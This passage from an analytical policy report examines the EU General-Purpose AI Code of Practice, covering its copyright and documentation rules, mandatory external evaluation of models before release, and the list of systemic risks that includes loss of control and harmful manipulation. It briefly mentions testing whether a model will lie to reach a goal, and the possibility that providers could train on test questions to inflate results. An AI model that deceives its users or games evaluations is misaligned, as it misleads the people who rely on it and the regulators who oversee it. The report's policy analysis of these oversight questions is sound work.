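| Datasets from third parties | A policy to comply with EU copyright law | Second: seek assurances from suppliers and check them. Third: try to find out whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No due diligence measure |
| Copyright opt-outs | "Identify and comply with" them, "including through state-of-the-art technologies" | Obey robots.txt and make best efforts on other machine-readable opt-outs | Obey robots.txt and other protocols that are standardised, or widely adopted and generally agreed |
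| Infringing outputs | No specific mention | Third: reasonable efforts against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | "Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" |
| Amount of training data | Number of data points | Third: at least two significant figures | Two significant figures for the AI Office, one for national authorities |
| Inference compute | Compute used for training, and the model's energy consumption | Second: listed under computational resources. Third: listed under energy | Kept under energy |
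| AI systems | Risks from a model's development, release or use | Second: consider how the model could be built into systems | Consider "reasonably foreseeable" system architecture and software |

### Copyright

The due diligence complaint was partly right. Copying a dataset that someone else collected is still copying, so a copyright compliance policy has to cover such data. But the drafters devised the procedure in the second draft themselves. Under the version the European Commission published, signatories would ask suppliers of private datasets for assurances about copyright status and lawful access, then examine whether the assurances were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, particularly for public datasets, signatories would analyse random samples and would not have to check every work.

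Microsoft wanted this measure and another on lawful access deleted. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, the third draft reduced this measure to reasonable efforts to get "adequate information" about whether the crawlers had respected robots.txt. Ebers still found no such obligation in the Act.

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) no longer includes the measure, so signatories do not have to promise to follow a checking procedure. The chapter adds that copyright law still applies to content that third parties have scraped and signatories use for training. Signatories can therefore still be liable for using the data, and Bitkom read the change too broadly when it treated it as a general release from responsibility.

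The drafters also replaced the broad measure on lawful access with a commitment not to bypass technical barriers such as paywalls. The duty to avoid piracy sites now covers sites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. Both changes made companies' obligations clearer.

Article 53 of the AI Act expressly requires providers to identify and comply with copyright opt-outs, so the objection that the Code's rules on them went beyond the Act is wrong. In one respect, the third draft was weaker than the law. Slaughter and May pointed out that it required only "best efforts" on opt-outs other than robots.txt, whereas the duty in the EU's 2019 copyright directive is absolute. A company training a model in the EU could follow the draft and still lose the legal exception that allows text and data mining.

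The final text removes "best efforts" but limits which protocols signatories must follow. Rightsholders may still reserve their rights "in any appropriate manner", so the Code does not cover every valid opt-out. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, saw an advantage in naming the accepted protocols. It said in *EU AI Act* (2025) that clear rules help small developers with few lawyers, but thought the third draft left exemptions for small companies unclear.

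Companies had a better case on infringing outputs. Ebers argued that neither the Act nor the copyright directive makes model providers responsible for infringements that occur when others use their models. But Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, "in particular", with opt-outs. A provider could reasonably include outputs in that policy, especially if it runs its own chatbot. However, the final measure also applies when another company builds the product, and the drafters dropped the third draft's restriction to repeated infringement. Article 53 can support such a measure but does not clearly require it.

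The complaints procedure has the weakest basis in the AI Act, because Article 53 does not mention complaints. Signatories must let rightsholders complain electronically and must act on complaints within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. The drafters narrowed the procedure after the second draft, from complaints about unauthorised use of works to complaints that a signatory had broken the copyright chapter. It is still an additional duty, so the claim that the Code went beyond the Act is correct here. CCIA Europe's objection to new requirements for search engines is not correct, because the final text only encourages search companies not to penalise sites that opt out, much as the second draft did.

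### Documentation

In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft objected to reporting data points "in exact numbers versus ranges." Annex XI of the AI Act already requires companies to document the number of data points, so the Code's drafters chose only the precision. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* asked for at least two significant figures, not exact numbers. A company reporting 30 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, would reveal only that the true number was between 29.5 and 30.5 trillion.

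The final version, in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, gives national authorities the data count to only one significant figure, which would widen that range to between 25 and 35 trillion. Companies that build on the model do not receive the count. National authorities also get ranges for training time and parameter counts, and only the order of magnitude of training compute. These changes meet part of the industry's request for less precise reporting, while the AI Office can still obtain more precise figures. The complaint that data counts went beyond the Act is incorrect.

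It is less clear whether the request for information on inference compute went beyond the Act. Microsoft argued that the Act concerns only compute used in developing a model. This is correct for the item on computational resources, where the Code's second draft had put the request. But Annex XI separately requires the model's known or estimated energy consumption, without limiting it to training, and allows providers to estimate unknown energy use from computing resources.

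The final form in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) puts inference compute under "Energy consumption (during training and inference)". That heading gives the request a defensible but indirect basis, since providers report the energy used in training but not in inference. For inference, they choose one task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and report the number of operations it takes and the hardware used, which is a small burden.

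Microsoft was also right that the third draft went beyond the Act on training data. Providers were to describe what they had done "to address" harmful content and personal data, while the Act refers to measures for detecting unsuitable data sources. In the final form, which follows the Act more closely, providers describe how they detect unsuitable sources "considering the model's intended uses". The examples include illegal content and unlawfully processed personal data.

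The drafters also shortened the time that providers must keep old versions of the documentation. The third draft required providers to keep them for ten years after a model left the market, which eco had criticised. The final text counts the ten years from when the model enters the market.

### Models and finished systems

Microsoft wanted the Code to cover only models because the Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products that companies build with models. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, it objected to evaluating models for all existing and future deployment scenarios relevant to a risk, and said the Act's rules on high-risk systems already covered system-level risks. In response to the Code's third draft, it proposed making information about systems an optional indicator.

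The Act's wording does not support such a strict separation between models and systems. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from the "use" of their models, and people normally use a model through a system. The definition of systemic risk also refers to harm that can spread "across the value chain", which includes the companies that build on a model.

The rules on high-risk systems would also leave gaps because they apply only to listed uses. For example, someone could use an ordinary coding assistant to prepare a cyberattack. If the model provider ignored how its model behaves inside such products, it could miss a risk that no high-risk assessment would catch.

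Microsoft was right that a model provider cannot predict every product its customers will build, and that monitoring those products can raise privacy problems and conflict with the rules that heavily regulated customers must follow. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* therefore says in a recital that it concerns models, not AI systems, but that risk assessments should include the system context "as reasonably foreseeable". That context covers the software around a model and the computing resources available to it during use.

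The claim that the Code regulates finished systems therefore does not hold for the final text. Another recital gives companies more reason to worry about the Code's scope. It calls for "purposive interpretation" of the measures in light of the goal of reducing systemic risk, which could let the AI Office read a measure broadly when its wording is unclear.

### The adequacy assessment and the chairs' statement

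The Commission published its opinion on the Code on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. It found that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025). It also found that the Code's reporting commitments were adequate for the time being, even without formal KPIs.

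The Commission's adequacy opinion is only limited evidence against the overreach claim. The adequacy test mainly measures whether a code covers enough, so a code that covers all the obligations and adds several more could still pass. The Commission was also judging a text whose drafting its own AI Office had organised.

The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the Safety and Security chapter had published a statement with the final text in July. They described the chapter as "a way of complying" with the Act's duties on systemic risk, which leaves room for other ways, and said they had faced "challenging legal constraints". They also recommended measures to the Commission that were outside the Code's reach, such as expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and creating a unit to follow developments in the most advanced AI.

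The chairs' main legal concern was who would have to comply. They had written the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk models. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them no longer among the most advanced. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than compute, and give providers a quick way to contest their classification. They also wanted the Commission to state that the duties concern only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

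In March 2025, Hugging Face had already doubted the chairs' assumption that the measures would apply to only a handful of frontier providers, because small teams were increasingly building state-of-the-art systems, partly with open models. If Hugging Face was right, even measures that closely follow Article 55 could become disproportionate, because a small team with far fewer people might have to meet a standard designed for those providers.

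## External assessment before a model is released

Mandatory third-party assessment became the most disputed measure in the Code. CCIA Europe said it was one of the ideas legislators had rejected. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), a position paper for the think tank interface, explained that in such an assessment, people independent of the provider usually review how it manages risk and run tests designed to draw harmful or unwanted output from the model. Providers already test their own models, so the dispute was about whether outsiders must also do so before a release.

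### Four versions of the measure

Sub-Measure 17.1 of the first draft, published by the European Commission in November 2024, committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The testers could include the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators". The sub-measure listed no exemptions, although the broader Measure 17 applied only "as appropriate". The drafters asked participants who would count as an appropriate evaluator, when outside assessment would be "counterproductive or unnecessary", and how the Code could allow for "the current immaturity of the industry". They were therefore worried about a shortage of evaluators before any company had commented on the draft.

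The second draft, also published by the European Commission, was much more specific. Under Measure 16.1, signatories would have "qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment" before placing a model on the market. A risk needed external assessment only if the provider could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on sale in the EU, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, such as information relevant to national security. A provider that looked for a qualified assessor in good faith and found none could rely on its own assessment and explain why in its Model Report.

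Measure 16.2 covered the period after release. Providers of closed models would set up a "safe harbour regime", under which outside researchers who follow agreed rules can test a model without risking legal action or losing access. Researchers would get "secure and non-restrictive access" to released models. One of the draft's KPIs set a deadline of 30 days from a formal request, "barring exceptional circumstances". Another let researchers publish their findings after giving the provider 60 days' notice.

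In the third draft, Commitment II.11 required "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", unless the model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". The duty now covered every systemic risk the provider had identified. A model was still exempt if it was similarly safe to one already on the market, but the draft replaced the loose test of "sufficient evidence" with a list of criteria. The provider's own expertise no longer affected whether the duty applied. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed the changes because they made it harder for providers to "self-exclude". The drafters also gave companies more time by starting the duty on 2 November 2025, three months after the Act's own obligations began.

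In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues moved the measure to Appendix 3.5 of the final Safety and Security chapter. Signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to their own, unless one of two exemptions applies. The external evaluators test the model but, unlike in the third draft, do not have to review the provider's wider reasoning about whether the model's risks are acceptable. The final chapter also no longer has a separate start date in November.

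After release, signatories give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators also see any chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The final text drops the 30-day indicator and sets no deadline for granting access.

| Text | Before release | When a provider can go without | Researchers' wait before publishing |
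|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Sufficient independent expert testing | Not specified | Not specified |
| Second draft | Outside assessment of some risks | No added risk and enough in-house expertise, or a failed search | 60 days |
| Third draft | Outside assessment of all identified systemic risks | Similarly safe or safely derived model, or a failed search | At most 30 days, with an exception for dangerous findings |
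| Final Code | Outside model evaluations for all identified systemic risks | Similarly safe model, or a failed search | At most 30 business days, with an exception for exceptional cases |

### The providers' concerns and the drafters' answers

The second draft's "explanation of changes" for Measure 16.1 records providers' feedback on the first draft. They objected to strict mandates while the field of outside evaluators "remains nascent", and they feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company would in effect need permission to release a model. They also thought outside assessment might be "unnecessary and onerous". Other participants wanted mandatory testing before deployment, and some wanted stricter requirements than those in the first draft.

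The drafters responded by requiring external assessment only in specified cases and exempting providers that looked for a suitable assessor but couldn't find one. They addressed the concern about pre-approval by pointing out that a provider would submit the results only at release, in its Model Report, and could disagree with the assessors' recommendations. They also enlarged the pool of assessors by allowing government bodies and assessors outside the EU to do the work.

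Testing after release met less opposition at first. The drafters noted that "few respondents objected" to it in the first draft, but the later, more detailed version did meet resistance. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft said that giving evaluators time, computing budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access on request went far beyond current practice. It preferred arrangements such as bug bounties, which reward people who find and report flaws.

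The drafters conceded several of these points in the third draft, according to the explanations in the version published by the European Commission. They dropped the phrase "non-restrictive access" and confirmed that access through an API, an interface that lets outsiders query a model without holding a copy, would be enough. Companies had also worried about evaluators who would not agree to protect trade secrets. The new draft let a provider reject such evaluators, even if that left it with no evaluator at all. The drafters added that the AI Office would not necessarily take part in assessments before release, since signatories could choose any qualified assessor.

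By March 2025, the providers had won concessions on most of the practical points, but they still opposed the requirement for external assessment before release. Papadopoulos of DOT Europe told Euronews (2025) that it was "not an obligation in the AI Act itself".

### Recital 114

The legal argument depends on one phrase in the Act's preamble, where Recital 114 calls on providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quoted the phrase and concluded that the Act did not yet provide for the kind of external audits in the Code's first draft.

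Microsoft relied on the word "or" when it argued, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, that the recital "explicitly allows providers to choose" between internal and external testing. The drafters based their interpretation on the recital's phrase "as appropriate", and said this was consistent with naming the cases in which outside assessment was appropriate, as they had done in the second draft.

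Microsoft is right that the Act contains no general duty to use outside evaluators. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art but does not specify who must run them, and the recital accepts that internal testing can sometimes be enough. But the words "as appropriate" suggest that the answer depends on the model and the risk, rather than leaving the choice entirely to companies. A voluntary code can reasonably say when outside testing is appropriate, provided that a company can still show the AI Office by other means that its internal tests were sufficient. The measure is best described as a demanding method for meeting Article 55, and the industry's claim that it has no basis in the Act goes too far.

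Microsoft proposed an amendment that would have made outside assessment optional. The amendment encouraged it only if the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. In the second draft, either additional risk or a lack of expertise had been enough to trigger the measure. Under Microsoft's version, a company with a large safety team would not even be encouraged to seek an outside test, however dangerous its new model might be. The companies with the largest teams are also likely to build the most capable models.

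### Whether legislators had rejected it

CCIA Europe (2024) made a stronger claim than Microsoft. It said the EU's legislators had "explicitly rejected" mandatory third-party assessment during the negotiations, and warned that the Code could become "an undemocratic vehicle" for overturning their decision.

Accounts of the negotiations support only part of this. On 7 November 2023 the Spanish presidency of the Council, which was leading the talks for the member states, proposed rules for "high-impact" foundation models, the term then used for the most powerful general-purpose models. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the proposal involved adversarial evaluations by "internal or qualified external red teams", groups that act as attackers. The choice between internal and external testers was therefore already under discussion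 a month before the final deal.

Some organisations asked for more outside testing. RCG, a group that studies global catastrophic risks, called in its *Position Paper AI Act Trilogue* for the Act to "explicitly require" testing led by independent auditors. Part of the industry was also open to outside testing. Hub France IA's *Statement GPAI AI Act*, published on the French AI association's website, proposed exempting developers from further obligations if they published enough about their models. Before entering the market, closed models would need regular tests by outsiders vetted by the AI Office. Independent auditors would check them afterwards.

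France, Germany and Italy preferred self-regulation and did not support the presidency's approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*, published days before the talks were due to resume on 6 December. Digital Watch's *Spanish EU Presidency concludes AI Act technical work ahead of December ‘trilogue’* reports that leading members of the European Parliament responded to the three governments with their own proposal.

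The final Act has no duty of the kind RCG wanted, so legislators did decline to make outside testing compulsory for every powerful model. This gives CCIA Europe some support. But the final wording of Recital 114 closely resembles the presidency's, which left both options open. CCIA Europe cited no evidence from the negotiating record, and without it, "explicitly rejected" overstates what is known. It is safer to conclude that legislators left the question open and that the drafters of the Code later answered it for companies that chose to sign.

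### The case for outside evaluators

Soder and Oueslati's main argument is about conflicts of interest. They wrote that relying on internal tests alone is like letting providers write their own exams and then grade themselves. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, and its testers have a lot of room for judgement in deciding which tasks to set, how hard to push the model and what counts as success. They can make a model look safer than it is without falsifying anything.

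They supported this with the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing. Enron and Wirecard show that companies cannot always be trusted to report on themselves, but both had outside auditors who approved accounts that turned out to be false. The two cases therefore also show that an outside check can fail when the company chooses and pays the people who carry it out.

Soder and Oueslati pointed out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo an external audit every year, even though those audits also involved sensitive technology and began with few experienced auditors. Medical devices and machinery can need third-party assessment too. "If syringes and boilers are subject to third-party assessment", they asked, why not these models? One answer is that boiler inspectors have established standards to apply, while AI testers are still developing theirs. The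 platform audits are a closer match because they began before audit methods were settled.

Their economic argument reverses the industry's. A carmaker can insist that its suppliers certify their parts, but a small European company building on a large American model has to accept the terms it is offered. If nobody independent has tested the model, the small company bears the legal and reputational risk or pays for tests itself. Assessing the model once, at the provider, could spare many customers from repeating the work. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar comparison with car engines, which regulators can check once instead of testing every vehicle that uses them. A single assessment helps customers only if they learn something from it, however, and Appendix 3.5 does not require signatories to share the evaluators' reports with customers.

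Soder and Oueslati called the cost of external assessment minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training. The Ada Lovelace Institute said that testing, monitoring and transparency together cost a small fraction of what developers spend on computing power to train a model covered by the rules. They are probably right about the largest developers, but neither published an estimate, and the industry's argument is just as short of figures.

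### Too few evaluators

The shortage of evaluators was the industry's best practical objection, and the drafters never denied it. How serious the shortage is depends on how many models need testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that about 25 models would fall under the systemic-risk rules in March 2025. A small profession could test that many, but it would struggle with the hundreds that the chairs later feared, especially since each risk needs its own specialists and an expert in cyberattacks may know little about biological weapons.

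Soder and Oueslati argued that requiring external assessment would help end the shortage of evaluators, because new evaluation organisations need to know that they will have customers. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators and governments to fund them. They proposed exempting a provider only if a four-week search found nobody qualified.

The final Code adopts a search of about that length, giving the example of a public call open for 20 business days, up from two weeks in the third draft. A shortage of evaluators therefore cannot stop a company from releasing a model. This resolves the objection for companies but does less for safety, because the exemption applies when no outside evaluator has looked at the model.

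A reluctant provider could also use the exemption to avoid external assessment, by publishing a call with a timetable or terms that deter suitable applicants. Two provisions limit this. The provider must explain to the AI Office in its Model Report how it met the conditions, and it must count the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. How well these work depends on how closely the AI Office reads the explanations.

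Small and medium-sized signatories can ask the AI Office for help, and the office "may provide support or resources" but has no duty to do so.

### A licence to release

The final text does not create the pre-approval regime that critics feared. The provider decides whether its model's risks are acceptable, and neither the evaluators nor the AI Office has to agree before the release. The provider normally sends the AI Office its Model Report by the day the model goes on the market. If the office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends a shorter interim version without delay.

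Evaluators have some influence. The provider must describe whether and how their input affected its decision, and include any available reports from them. A company that released a model against its evaluators' advice would therefore give the regulator a record of the disagreement, which puts pressure on the company but falls far short of a licensing requirement.

Delay is the more serious burden. The Code suggests that 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. If a provider also needed 20 business days to find an evaluator first, the two steps would take eight weeks. It can avoid much of this delay by starting the search while the model is still in training, as the Code's reference to "early search efforts" implies. The same 20-day guideline applies to the provider's own evaluation teams, so external evaluators could work at the same time.

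### Secrets and access

An evaluator who can only chat with the finished product may miss a dangerous ability that safeguards hide but that someone could later uncover by removing them. The final Code therefore calls for "adequate access", including, where appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safeguards and to technical details such as the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Evaluators should also get relevant information about the training data, a sufficient computing budget and engineering help.

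Every item on that list increases the risk of a leak. The Decoder raised this problem in 2024, noting that testers would need expertise in the most advanced technology and would have to keep what they learned to themselves. Under the Code, evaluators qualify only if they have suitable information security and, when they need commercially confidential information, agree to protect it. Signatories can add their own security measures.

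These conditions largely answer the objection about trade secrets, but they could allow a provider to draft a confidentiality agreement so broad that serious evaluators refuse to sign it, and then report that it could not find an evaluator. The final text discourages this by requiring that evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings, within existing confidentiality obligations. It does not specify how much a provider may reasonably classify as confidential.

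The Code also protects evaluators. Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests before release without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise a provider could train its model on the test questions, which would improve the next round of results without making the model any safer. After release, signatories may use the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, such as those against intentionally disrupting the service or misusing customers' data.

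Independence is harder to secure. The final chapter defines an independent evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. But the provider selects the evaluator, and so few companies need this kind of work that an evaluation firm might earn most of its income from two or three of them. The chapter does not limit how much may come from one customer, so it only partly fixes the weakness that Enron and Wirecard exposed. The accreditation scheme that Soder and Oueslati proposed would have helped.

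### A worked example

Suppose a provider has released Model A after assessing it under the Code, finding its risks acceptable and sending its Model Report to the AI Office. The provider now wants to release a successor, Model B. Whether outsiders must evaluate B depends on how it compares with A, which the provider judges separately for each systemic risk.

Model A must first qualify as a "safe reference model". It does, because it has been through the full process, the provider knows its own model well, and nothing has since suggested that its risks are unacceptable. Model B then counts as similarly safe for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

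- the provider foresees no materially different way in which B could cause the harm
- B scores no higher than A on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk
- no known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards or new abilities, could be expected to increase the risk materially

The provider must allow a wide enough safety margin for errors in the measurements.

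If B is a smaller and cheaper version of A that scores lower on everything and has the same safeguards, it will probably meet all three conditions for every risk. The provider can then release it without outside evaluators and explain the comparison in the Model Report. The provider also does not have to give researchers free access after release. Another outside evaluation would add cost and regulators would learn little from it, so requiring one would have been hard to defend.

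Now suppose that B is the new flagship. Its success rate on tests of hacking ability has risen from 40% to 60%, while its scores on biology tests have not changed. B is not similarly safe for cyberattacks, so the provider must look for outside evaluators for that risk, but may still be exempt for biological weapons. If B can also run long laboratory-planning tasks with tools that A could not use, equal biology scores may not be enough for that exemption, because the new ability could enable harm in a different way.

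The provider publishes a call for cyber evaluators during training and keeps it open for 20 business days. If a qualified team applies, the provider gives it access and time to test B. If the only applicants lack adequate security, the provider can rely on the second exemption and proceed with its internal results, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty. If those results put B only just within the provider's limits, this allowance could put B over them, and the provider would have to add safeguards or restrict the release.

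Frontier developers usually release a new flagship because it can do more than the last one, so the similarity exemption will mostly benefit smaller models and modest updates, which is sensible. But the exemption has two gaps. First, any model placed on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference model even if no outsider ever tested it, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to think it unsafe. Second, a reference model could have been released without outside evaluation because its provider searched for an evaluator and found none. A successor judged similar to it would then be exempt too.

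If A later stops qualifying as a reference model, for example because researchers discover a serious flaw, the provider has six months to find another reference model for B or carry out the steps it had skipped. B can remain on sale during that time unless the provider finds B's risks unacceptable.

### External testing in practice

Some companies already allowed outside testing before the Code appeared, but they decided whom to admit, what to show them and for how long. In its paper on the second draft, Microsoft described "still-evolving norms" under which companies gave selected assessors access before or after release, with strict guidelines and confidentiality restrictions. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that the third draft largely drew on companies' existing practices and international commitments they had already made. The final Code lets companies choose their evaluators but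 sets minimum conditions for what evaluators are shown and for how long.

Counting how many signatories have met those conditions is difficult because most of the relevant information goes to the AI Office. A Model Report describes the access, time and resources that outside evaluators received, or the evaluators send this information to the office themselves. The report also explains why the provider chose those evaluators, or why it had none. Signatories publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary needs to contain only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. A company can therefore announce that outsiders tested its model without disclosing how long they had or whether they saw a version without safeguards.

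The first year is also a poor guide to compliance. Because the AI Office was lenient towards signatories until August 2026, a missing evaluation during that period did not necessarily mean that a company had broken its commitments.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to commission independent evaluations itself under Article 92 of the Act, for instance through its scientific panel. Joel Christoph of the Harvard Kennedy School explained this power in an article summarised in The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*. Because the power comes from the Act, it also applies to companies that did not sign the Code. A signatory that reports a failed search for evaluators could still have its model assessed by evaluators it did not choose.

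## Which risks developers must assess

The Safety and Security chapter commits providers to assessing "systemic risks", a term the AI Act defines without listing the dangers it covers. Such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Companies could disagree about which dangers fit this definition, so the drafters wrote a list. Every signatory must fully assess the risks on the mandatory part of the list. For any other risk, the provider first decides whether it is systemic for its model, and assesses it further only if it is.

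Putting a risk on the mandatory list creates a lot of work for developers. In the final chapter, Samwald and colleagues call for five things for each identified risk: scenarios of how the harm could happen, a search for existing evidence, tests of the model, an estimate of the risk, and monitoring after release.

In a note in the Code's second draft, the European Commission's AI Office said that "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that did not sign, and that its own guidelines might be a better place for the lists of risks. The lists stayed in the Code, so a provider that does not sign can still argue that a listed risk is not systemic, although Article 55 of the AI Act requires it to assess any systemic risks its model may pose.

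### Three versions of the list

In the table, "mandatory" means that signatories must treat the risk as systemic without first deciding whether it meets the definition.

| Risk | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
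| Harmful manipulation | Mandatory, if large-scale | Mandatory | Mandatory, with a new definition |
| Illegal discrimination | Mandatory, if large-scale | Optional | Provider must consider it |
| Privacy | Provider must consider it | Optional | Provider must consider it |
| Other threats to democratic processes | Provider must consider them | Optional | Provider must consider them |

For the second draft, the drafters chose five risks that model providers would have to assess. Their criteria included whether major international reports recognised a risk and whether a provider could meaningfully assess it, even if the provider could not reduce it. They included discrimination because a biased model could affect many people through automated decisions, or pass its bias to the many products built on it. They excluded intentional misuse from the discrimination category.

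In the third draft, the drafters moved discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", as Google and Microsoft had asked. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, reports that the drafters thought the optional risks were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms. Providers would consider these risks where they were reasonably foreseeable, and select a risk for full assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

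### The dispute over harmful manipulation

Microsoft wanted the mandatory list to be shorter still. In its April 2025 paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it asked the drafters to move harmful manipulation to an appendix that providers were only encouraged to consider. It argued that mandatory risks had to be "specific, clear, and assessable at model level", and that manipulation depends heavily on how someone builds a model into a product. A developer testing the bare model would therefore struggle to measure it. Microsoft also thought Article 5 of the Act already dealt with the problem by banning AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques.

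The internet association eco made a milder version of the same complaint. It considered the definition of harmful manipulation too broad and argued that providers cannot foresee every use of their models, so the companies running the finished systems should deal with manipulation where possible. Hugging Face objected to the whole mandatory list, which it expected to shut smaller developers and researchers out of building these models. It considered cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four risks.

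Manipulation is harder to test for than hacking, where a model either breaks into a test system or does not. But a developer can have people discuss a subject with its model and measure how much their views change, or check whether the model will lie to achieve a goal. Neither test shows whether a real campaign would succeed, because that also depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches. Tests for biological risks have the same limit, because building a weapon also requires materials and laboratory skill that no model supplies, but Microsoft did not ask to remove those risks from the list.

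The argument from Article 5 is weaker. The article bans certain products, but it does not require anyone to find out how persuasive a model is before releasing it, and it would not deter a foreign government running an influence operation.

The drafters kept harmful manipulation on the mandatory list but rewrote its definition. In the final chapter, it means enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The definition emphasises extended conversations and influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect.

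This definition would cover a model that could hold thousands of tailored conversations with voters while posing as their neighbours. It probably would not cover a model that repeats a factual error to many users, because the error is not strategic. The wording also directs providers towards abilities they can test, such as a significant improvement in persuasion, which partly answers Microsoft's complaint. However, the final definition is wider in one respect. The second draft covered only large-scale manipulation, whereas deceiving a single minister or central banker could now count. Providers must also still judge when persuasion becomes distortion, so eco's objection to the breadth of the term retains some force.

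### The negotiators' letter of March 2025

While companies were trying to shorten the list of mandatory risks, some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act complained that the list was already too short. Soon after the third draft appeared, they wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed seven members of the European Parliament as signatories, although two of them had left it by then. The eighth was Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council during the Spanish presidency.

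In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), the negotiators objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", which "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement" between Parliament and Council. They cited case law of the EU's Court of Justice that reserves essential rules for legislators, and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary. CCIA Europe had also accused the drafters of overriding the legislators, but for demanding too much of developers rather than too little.

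The negotiators argued that the drafters had confused two legal questions: which models fall under the rules on systemic risk, and which risks their providers must assess. High-impact capabilities help determine which models are covered. Once a model is covered, the negotiators argued, its provider must assess every serious risk it poses to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, whether or not the risk comes from an advanced capability. They compared this to the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms designated as very large to assess a range of risks. They also pointed out that the Commission can designate a model because of its reach.

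The Act's wording does not fully support them. The letter quoted the part of the definition that mentions fundamental rights but left out the condition that a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The drafters took their condition directly from the Act. But the definition also names fundamental rights, and Recital 110 gives bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of what these models can cause. If hardly any risk to rights could qualify, those words would have little purpose.

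"Suddenly" was also an overstatement. Assessing privacy risks was not mandatory in the second draft, and election interference, one of the letter's main concerns, was an example of harmful manipulation there. Large-scale discrimination was the clearest case of a risk dropped from the mandatory list between the two drafts.

### Other criticism of the third draft

CDT argued that discrimination could qualify even under the drafters' own test. It cited research finding that larger language models could show more prejudice against speakers of African American English even as they processed the dialect better. This finding supports CDT's argument by linking the harm to growing capability, but it concerns one form of bias and does not show that discrimination in general grows as models advance.

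CDT also doubted that other laws would fill the gap. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a company that only develops models would not have to do them. How data protection law applies to a model depends on the case. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems cover products in listed uses, and even then the maker only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by supplying technical information.

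A company that sells job-screening software built on another company's model cannot retrain that model if it ranks some applicants lower because of how they write. The software company can test its own product, add corrections or switch models, so the law still gives applicants some protection. But each company using the model would have to discover the flaw for itself. The drafters' reliance on "other parts of the AI Act" looked even weaker in 2026, when the AI Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems.

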